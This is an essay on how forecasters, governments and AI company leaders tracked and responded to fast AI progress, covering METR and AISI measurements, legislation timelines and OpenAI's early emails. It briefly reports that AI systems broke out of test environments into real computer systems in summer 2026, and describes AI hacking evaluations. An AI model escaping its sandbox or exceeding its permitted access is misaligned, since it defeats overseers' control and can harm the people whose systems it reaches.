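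In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, organized a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI's scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberately misleading images, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

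Forecasters badly underestimated the MATH result, but probably not because of exponential growth bias. The benchmark was only a few months old, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and a percentage score can't keep doubling because it is capped at 100%. The high score came from a Google model that had extra training on scientific and mathematical text. The forecasters' failure to foresee that jump is little evidence of whether they could have followed a smooth curve.

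In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores AI reached on several benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

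These results came from many of the same advances in language models, so they aren't independent. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on every question. The tournament is therefore good evidence that forecasters missed one very important development, but weaker evidence that they would miss the next one.

### The 2026 panel

Forecasters had much more data by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made between 20 April and 11 May. One question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach on METR's test by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude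 Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

The record had therefore passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months to go. Even if it had doubled only every seven months, it would have passed the experts' median within another month. Anthropic called its next Mythos model, released in June, the most capable it had trained. The medians were almost certainly too low, but it is hard to know by how much because METR has difficulty measuring the newest models.

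It is less clear whether the forecasts were low because of caution or growth bias. The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. The experts may have understood doubling but trusted the long-run trend more than the recent one. Using METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. But a straight line at the recent pace, adding 45 minutes every 131 days, gives 3 hours, which is exactly what the public predicted and not far below the experts' forecast.

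The panel also predicted when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours, which allows a better test. The table extends each group's forecast for 2026 by adding the same number of minutes every month, and compares the date it reaches 8 hours with the date the group gave.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | When a straight line from that forecast reaches 8 hours | Group's median date for 8 hours |
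|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' dates fit a straight line surprisingly well. The experts and the public gave later dates than a straight line implies, so growth bias can't fully explain either group's answers. Some presumably expected progress to slow, and others may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an 8-hour horizon. Medians for two questions can also come from different people, so the table can't show how any individual reasoned. Still, if the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the experts' own figure for 2026, it would reach 8 hours in September 2027, at least two years before their median date.

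Even careful forecasters can predict too little growth if the trend speeds up. Someone who correctly compounded METR's seven-month doubling time would still have expected far less than Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, because the actual doubling time had become shorter. Checking the doubling time more often might have helped.

The wording of a question can also produce late dates. The same panel's median expert thought AGI would arrive in 2050, assuming it comes this century. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists had to predict when more than half the panel would agree that this had happened. A forecaster could expect dramatic progress by 2035 and still give a late date, because AI might still fall short in one occupation or experts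 might be slow to agree. A minister who heard only the 2050 date could wrongly conclude that the experts expect nothing important before then.

In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should be about equally likely to revise up or down, so a long run of upward revisions would suggest that they keep reacting too little, but this is only one revision.

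Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found a wider difference between insiders and the public. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so showing the public more demonstrations of current AI might not change many minds.

That pattern would appear if the public extended progress in a straight line and the staff extended it as an exponential. But Anthropic's employees also see unreleased models, chose to work at an AI company and may own shares in it. They could be better informed or too optimistic, and some are probably both. A survey can't settle this before 2030.

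### Forecasters who expected too much

A fair test has to include predictions that overestimated progress, and AI has a long history of them. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists in 2025. Neither man was extending a measured trend like METR's, so these mistakes are better evidence of how people judge the difficulty of a job than of how they judge exponential growth.

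Growth in the computing power used for the largest AI training runs also slowed. In 2018 OpenAI reported that this computing power had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than an 11-fold increase each year. Epoch AI later put the growth for leading models at four to five times a year. Extending OpenAI's trend for five years would have given roughly a 200,000-fold increase, while growth of 4.5 times a year gives about 1,800-fold. The forecast would have been about a hundred times too high, even though the later growth was still extremely fast.

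Experts can also overestimate growth, and the best-known case outside AI is world population. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in the late 1960s that rapid population growth would cause mass starvation. Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* explains that Ehrlich wrote near the peak of the growth rate, which has since fallen by more than half, and that farmers learned to grow far more food. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World's Population Hasn't Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century* shows that population grew almost linearly from 1961 to 2016.

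Someone with exponential growth bias would have predicted population better than Ehrlich did. The experiments can't capture this kind of lucky error, because the researchers decide in advance that the growth will continue. An official assessing AI has to judge whether growth will continue, and being good at calculating compound growth doesn't help with that. But an official who thinks growth will stop should be able to say roughly when and why, and many people in these experiments underestimated growth without any reason to think it would stop.

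## When governments noticed AI's growth and how long they took to act

Some governments now measure AI's progress themselves, so they don't have to rely on one official's guess about compound growth. But officials can have good measurements and still doubt that the trend will continue, or expect it to continue and do nothing. Acting has been by far the slowest step. The main laws on advanced AI have taken 22 to 39 months to take effect, while the measurements have gone out of date within a few months.

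### Measuring the trend

AISI is part of the British government and has tested leading AI systems since November 2023. It measures hacking ability with METR's method, using self-contained problems such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, so some of the task lengths could be very inaccurate.

The first public results came in December 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called the eight-month doubling time an estimated upper bound, so the true figure could well be shorter. It also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, which is sensible advice from a testing body. But someone in government has to make a forecast, and an official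 who used eight months as a best guess would have underestimated the pace of progress.

The 4.7-month estimate of February 2026 covers the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5 months, so the estimate didn't depend on one unusual result, and METR's software tasks gave a similar 4.2 months. But the estimate was internal at first, and by the time AISI published it, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already done far better than it implied.

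AISI's set of tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and completed the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the system could process. The earlier worked example, which started from Claude Sonnet 4.5, put an 8-hour system at least 23 months away. These results make that estimate look far too optimistic, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview little more than half a year after it released Sonnet 4.5.

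Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. Epoch AI's wider set of tests put Mythos Preview only about seven months ahead of trend, a smaller lead than these results suggest. However, the limit on text lowers the models' measured performance. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. To keep following the trend, a government has to keep building harder tests, as AISI is doing.

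AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks where an AI system has to carry out a whole attack after getting a foothold. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. An earlier version that AISI had tested did worse, so a government that checks only when companies announce new models can miss part of the rise. The simulated networks were small, though, and had no active defenses.

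The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says officials share such results with AI companies, security agencies and foreign partners, and developers use them to strengthen their safeguards. The government says it prefers flexible regulators to rigid rules. The factsheet names no level of hacking ability at which ministers would act differently, such as by asking a company to hold back a model. Without an agreed level, officials have to discuss whether each new measurement is bad enough to act on. Grace's suggestion of writing cautious rules before an emergency would fill this gap.

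The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tries to help governments plan without settling on one forecast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. They added scenarios and forecasts to this edition, using research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research.

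They also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Collingridge dilemma already includes the risk that a technology becomes entrenched, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk that a bad policy does too. Their report makes no policy recommendations, possibly because so many countries were involved, and it could be quoted in support of either waiting or acting.

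Such reports also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3.1 hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but by the spring an official who relied on an annual report could easily have underestimated the length of tasks agents could complete several-fold.

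### What officials believed

The best recent evidence on what American security officials expect comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. In the survey, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% expected them by 2035. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AGI by 2050, but that panel was forecasting a much stricter milestone.

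Yet when respondents described what their own community gets wrong about AI, almost all said their community underestimates the pace of progress. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had been having for years.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists agree it can be safe, supported the work. The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning people they could easily reach, and sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions. More than 93% of those who took part had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey is therefore good evidence of what attentive officials believe, but only second-hand evidence about inattentive ones. Like the participants in the infectious-disease experiment, these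 respondents could be right about other people and still be too slow in their own forecasts.

Respondents most often chose speed of response (59%) and laws and regulations (48%) as the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. They had already noticed the trend, so inattention can't be the only reason they expected their institutions to be slow. They also disagreed about whether the United States should concentrate on winning the competition or move resources into something like arms control, even if that made American AI less capable. Persuading more officials that AI is advancing quickly wouldn't settle that dispute.

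Many respondents were very worried. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. How the researchers recruited participants probably raised these figures, but even a much lower share would be striking in a group drawn mostly from government.

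Foreign policy experts surveyed in July 2026 were similarly pessimistic about institutions. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI by 2035, according to Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The experts disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether a few companies or dozens of countries would be able to build the most advanced AI.

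Neither survey can show when people changed their minds, because both took place after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and neither had an earlier round to compare with. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

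ChatGPT drew much more attention than earlier models, though it was not much more capable. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, and earlier versions had been available to programmers for more than two years. Local officials changed their views when they and their voters could try the technology for themselves. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, since GPT-4 and several popular image generators came out the same year. But the result supports the view that most people notice AI in bursts, even when its progress is smooth.

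Although these officials had noticed AI, 52% across the two rounds felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

### From proposals to laws

Legislators responded quickly to ChatGPT, as measured by the number of bills they proposed. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives an industry count of 1,134 state bills and 131 new laws for 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the yearly number of new state laws doubled about every seven months, as fast as METR's time horizon has grown since 2019.

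Most early state laws dealt with narrow matters, such as deepfakes in political advertising or police use of AI. Very few laws anywhere deal with the dangers of the most capable models, and those have taken much longer. The table lists the main ones, along with the voluntary testing that the US government set up after Mythos Preview.

| Measure | Starting point | Final approval | Took effect | Months from start to effect |
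|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Official proposal, April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | 39 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 | An earlier bill, SB 1047, February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 22 |
| US federal testing framework (voluntary) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | 4 |

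The European Union is the best example of a government acting without a shock. The European Commission published a discussion paper on AI regulation in February 2020 and proposed a law 14 months later, well before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. But the proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and barely covered models that could do almost anything. The Commission noticed AI early but partly misjudged what to prepare for, as did the royal commission that worried about dust from motor cars.

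ChatGPT's release made it obvious that the EU's AI bill lacked rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators took only a year to agree on these rules, in December 2023, because the bill was already well advanced. The rules took another 20 months to apply, and the Commission's power to fine companies for breaking them wasn't due to begin until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

Technology can also outgrow a law during such a wait. The strictest EU rules for general-purpose models apply by default to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which very few models had reached in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, which would be about twelve-fold in 20 months. The Commission can revise the threshold without a new law, which is the kind of correctable decision that Collingridge recommended.

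California's SB 53 came about because an earlier bill failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, which Amodei had mixed feelings about, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought it wrong to judge models by size and cost instead of how people use them, and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it 12 months after the veto, but the veto and the expert report were also part of the state's response.

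In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after it was introduced and 19 months after the legislature passed it. California's law took effect about three months after it was signed. Some of the delay that people blame on inattention therefore comes from the start date legislators chose.

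Measured from the starting points in the table, all of these laws took longer than the 18 months assumed for a response in the earlier example. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, that example allowed 23 months of warning, so a government working at California's or New York's pace would have used nearly all of it even if it had noticed the trend immediately.

### Washington before and after Mythos Preview

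President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), his main response to the surge of interest in AI, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Among other things, the order required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The Trump administration then spent more than a year opposing new rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents passed a state House committee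 without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which failed.

The officials who wrote that letter had noticed AI. They thought regulation was a bigger danger than the technology, or at least that states shouldn't be the ones to regulate it. Their inaction was mostly due to a disagreement about policy, though it looks like an attention lag in the table of dates. More charts of AI's time horizon might not have changed their minds.

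Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos Preview prompted the administration to speed up policy work already under way. On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met Amodei. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a note from the law firm Lewis Brisbois, also names the new models as the catalyst for the order, which it calls a notable departure for an administration that had resisted almost anything that might slow AI down.

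The plan was weakened before Trump signed it. The administration considered mandatory reviews of new models and then dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). An early draft gave the government 90 days to examine each model. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day because he disliked parts of the order and worried about losing ground to China, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

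The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The order rules out using these provisions to require licences for new models.

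Agencies met the deadline. But Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) shows that it was still unpublished in September. The administration had an order about two months after Mythos Preview and a framework after about four, which is very fast for a government. It did this by skipping the steps that usually take longest, such as getting a majority in Congress and forcing companies to comply. Agencies could also build on voluntary testing that the Commerce Department had been doing for several years.

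A second burst of attention came that summer, when AI systems broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed one such incident on 21 July. By 3 August, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, members of a House subcommittee had requested a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents.

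On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an AI safety accord. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording on models that hack systems in unintended ways to the summer's disclosures. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump said companies should police themselves. He also set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by early February 2027, about ten months after Mythos Preview.

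Congress moved more slowly. Eight months after Mythos Preview, it still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July to set safety rules for the largest developers. By November the Democrat was rewriting it to keep stricter state laws in force, and the Republican had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

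States have gone further. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has passed laws on who may carry out such audits. Technology companies want one national standard instead, and some proposals in Congress would have frozen state AI laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the failed Utah bill, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years.

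### Long neglect and sudden reaction

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner offer a general explanation for this kind of record in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Politicians can deal with only a few problems at a time, and changing a policy takes hearings, bargaining and votes. They therefore tend to ignore a problem that grows gradually, while the gap between the problem and the policy widens. When something eventually forces them to look, they make a large change to catch up, which can go too far because the problem now gets more attention than it deserves.

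Suppose a government updates its AI rules only when AI's time horizon is 16 times as long as the rules assume, which takes four doublings. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, the government updates its rules every 32 months. Policy then changes in jumps even though AI improves steadily. A sudden fourfold increase in the time horizon would bring the next update forward by 16 months.

Jones and Baumgartner tested their theory on yearly changes in US government spending. They found far more tiny changes and more enormous ones than a bell curve would produce, and few of moderate size. The changes should roughly follow a bell curve if politicians respond in proportion to a steady flow of news about many problems. The pattern was stronger for budgets than for congressional hearings, which are much easier to arrange, as one would expect if the difficulty of acting causes it.

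The first half of the theory fits AI fairly well. Local officials and members of Congress became much more interested in AI within months of ChatGPT, after most of them had missed years of improvement in language models. The White House opposed new rules for over a year, then changed course within about two months of Mythos Preview. Harder actions also took longer, which fits the theory. An executive order, which needs one signature, took two months, whereas laws took about two years or more.

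The EU's 2021 proposal fits less well, since no crisis prompted it. There has also been little sign of overreaction. So far, American federal policy has looked more like neglect followed by a modest reaction. After ChatGPT's release, Congress introduced twice as many AI bills but passed no comprehensive law. After Mythos Preview, the administration considered mandatory reviews, settled for voluntary ones, and by September was endorsing self-policing.

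Jones and Baumgartner could reply that the large change is still to come. The November midterm elections may have brought it closer, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and many of them want to investigate AI companies. But the theory sets no limit on how long politicians can delay, so a few more years of inaction wouldn't refute it. It also describes the pattern in thousands of budget decisions, so a handful of AI policies can't seriously test it.

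### Waiting for a focusing event

Some AI safety advocates accept that their proposals are politically impossible today, but expect that to change after a *focusing event*, a sudden and visible event that puts an issue on the political agenda. Most of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey seem to agree that such a change would take something like an accident. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, thinks advocates shouldn't count on a focusing event to change the politics.

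His first reason is that the event may never come in a useful form. Improving safeguards should stop amateurs from doing small amounts of harm with AI, so the first people to get past them may be determined, well-funded groups who cause a disaster. The safeguards would then have prevented the small incidents that Christiano's view relies on as warnings, even if AI's abilities grew smoothly. Job losses could also build up without a dramatic month if companies hired slightly fewer people each year.

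Leicht also argues that near-misses have very little political effect, which was probably too pessimistic. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview before criminals had used it for a major attack, and the White House still changed its policy. The summer's incidents happened during tests and led to official inquiries within two weeks. But both episodes ended in voluntary measures, so he may be right that binding measures require actual harm.

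He also worries that people may not realize AI was responsible. An attack that AI helped plan can look like the work of a talented hacker, and politicians may respond by tightening network security without considering the models. The summer's incidents were easy to attribute because the companies reported them, which criminals won't do. Reporting rules like California's should help when something goes wrong inside a company, but governments would also need investigators who can recognize the use of AI in an ordinary-looking attack while politicians still care.

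Finally, the event may draw attention to a different problem. Leicht expects the first big public controversy about AI to be over something fairly minor, such as a deepfake. He thinks it will matter more than later ones because politicians will have taken sides by then. The American record only partly supports this. ChatGPT came first, but Biden's response to it lasted less than 15 months, and Mythos Preview could still influence a president who had rejected that response.

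His prediction of what the controversy would be about looks better. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. People who live near a data center have good reason to care about electricity prices and water. The measures might also slow AI down a little, but they don't directly address risks such as a model that can break into a hospital's network.

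Leicht advises preparing for several kinds of event and forming alliances with groups, such as unions, whose issues could suddenly become important. More than two dozen House members from both parties began such preparation in November by forming a caucus that, according to Lau and colleagues, will assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. The caucus could help Congress hold a hearing sooner after the next incident. It wouldn't shorten a delay like New York's, where the legislature voted in June 2025 for a law that takes effect in January 2027.

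## When company leaders noticed the trend and how far they acted on it

Leaders of AI companies had better data than these officials and stood to make a fortune by acting on it early. Some recognized the trend years before the public did, although the dates they predicted were often wrong. Others had employees building the technology but did little with it until a competitor's product became famous.

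### A formula for progress

*Scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to past results, that predict how much an AI model will improve as developers use more computing power, more data or a larger model. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, described such patterns for several kinds of AI. The best-known formulas came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which measured a model's *loss*, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then, co-wrote the paper.

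If developers use computing power C efficiently, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving it takes about a million times as much (2^20). The formula held over a hundred-million-fold range of computing power, with no sign of levelling off at the top. Anyone who believed it could expect steady improvement at a rapidly growing cost.

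However, most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on a particular task usually follows no predictable law, and sometimes jumps or gets worse as models grow. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence that accuracy often follows a simple formula under controlled conditions. Prediction is also improving. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network predicted models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2%, compared with 3.6% for a standard formula. But a leader who trusted the 2020 formula had little basis for predicting when AI would be able to write software or break into a network.

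In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that in 2017 he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few ingredients such as computing power, data and training time. When he first saw language models improve with scale in 2019, he thought there was about a 50% chance that this would lead to extremely powerful AI. He said progress since then had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted how central coding would become. He was most surprised by how few people had noticed the trend.

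People tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. Amodei said GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the memo, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so he may have the date wrong by a year. "Give or take a year or two" also allows for a large error. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a forecast that is two years off gets it wrong by a factor of about eleven.

Patel reminded Amodei of a forecast that is easier to check. Three years earlier, Amodei had told him to expect AI that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thought this had come true, but he had assumed such a system could also do a large share of office work, and it couldn't. Even with an accurate forecast of AI's abilities, someone can badly misjudge its effects.

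### What OpenAI's leaders wrote at the time

Emails from 2016 to 2018 are better evidence than recollections because the people who wrote them didn't know how things would turn out. OpenAI (2024) published some during a legal fight with Elon Musk, one of its founders. It chose which emails to release and blacked out many passages, so the selection probably favors OpenAI, but several of the forecasts are too embarrassing to have been chosen to make anyone look clever.

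In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that progress depended mainly on ideas from top people and that huge clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 and said that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year. He also thought the world was unprepared for how fast AI would improve.

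These emails make Amodei's account more plausible, since he worked with Sutskever, but they don't confirm what Amodei himself believed. They fit less well with OpenAI's later claim that it realized in early 2017 it would need billions of dollars a year. In July 2017 Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware in total might be enough to build AGI, and the expansion he wanted would have cost about $12 million up front.

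He was more specific about what would happen next:

| Date | Forecast by an OpenAI leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | AI masters the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month | It beat the best players after two months |
| June 2017 | A robot hand performs a difficult trick, such as solving a Rubik's cube, in six months | OpenAI was still planning to show such tricks 18 months later |
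| July 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI completely solve the problem of deliberately misleading images by the end of August | Such images still fooled AI in 2022 |
| July 2017 | Robotics is completely solved within three years | Still unsolved in 2026 |
| July 2017 | AI consistently wins programming competitions within three years | It took several years longer |
| January 2018 | OpenAI solves AI safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years | Still unsolved in 2026 |

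Sutskever wrote the first five forecasts, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote the last. Almost all the forecasts were too early, the opposite of the error most people made in the experiments on exponential growth. OpenAI's leaders also expected the largest gains to come from games in which AI competed against copies of itself. They correctly predicted that computing power would matter enormously, but they were mostly wrong about what it would achieve first. An official relying on these forecasts would have prepared for capable robots by 2020, seen none, and perhaps started ignoring OpenAI's predictions just before language models took off.

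Musk, by contrast, was too certain that OpenAI would fail. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant compared with Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI later raised billions, so his condition arguably keeps the forecast from being wrong, but anyone who is certain that a rival will fail has no reason to keep watching it.

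Seeing the trend changed what OpenAI did. Its leaders decided in the summer of 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and they announced one about 20 months later, in March 2019. That is nearly as long as New York's RAISE Act took. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive, and OpenAI rejected his terms within a few months. Most of the delay came afterwards, while its leaders looked for another way to raise the money. Evidently, small organizations full of people who believe in the trend can be slow to respond too.

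### Companies that moved late

In June 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted in an email that he had missed the trend. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that became public as a court exhibit, discusses why Microsoft should work with OpenAI. Scott had been "highly dismissive" of the leading AI labs while they competed to build game-playing systems, and he called this a mistake.

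Scott changed his mind after Microsoft tried to copy BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the design but took about six months to train the model, because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. By then Google had been working with BERT for a year and was using similar models to improve its search results. Scott concluded in an email to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its AI work. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted the deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's push into AI. Scott seems to have recognized the trend when his own engineers struggled to do what Google had already done, which was more personal evidence than a chart of AI progress.

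Google had noticed AI long before ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it an "AI-first" company in 2016 (Kahn, 2023, *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*). Google's researchers had developed the technology behind ChatGPT, and the company had already built LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival it. But in December 2022 Grant and Metz reported that ChatGPT's release had led Google's management to declare a "code red". Pichai reassigned teams, including some from the trust and safety department, to prepare AI products for a conference expected in May.

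Google had reasons to hold back. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a perfect answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an ad. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told employees that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. Five days after ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2022) wrote that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had plenty of time and little to gain from rushing. Google's leaders learned from ChatGPT that millions of people would use a chatbot even though it made mistakes, but they learned little about what AI could do.

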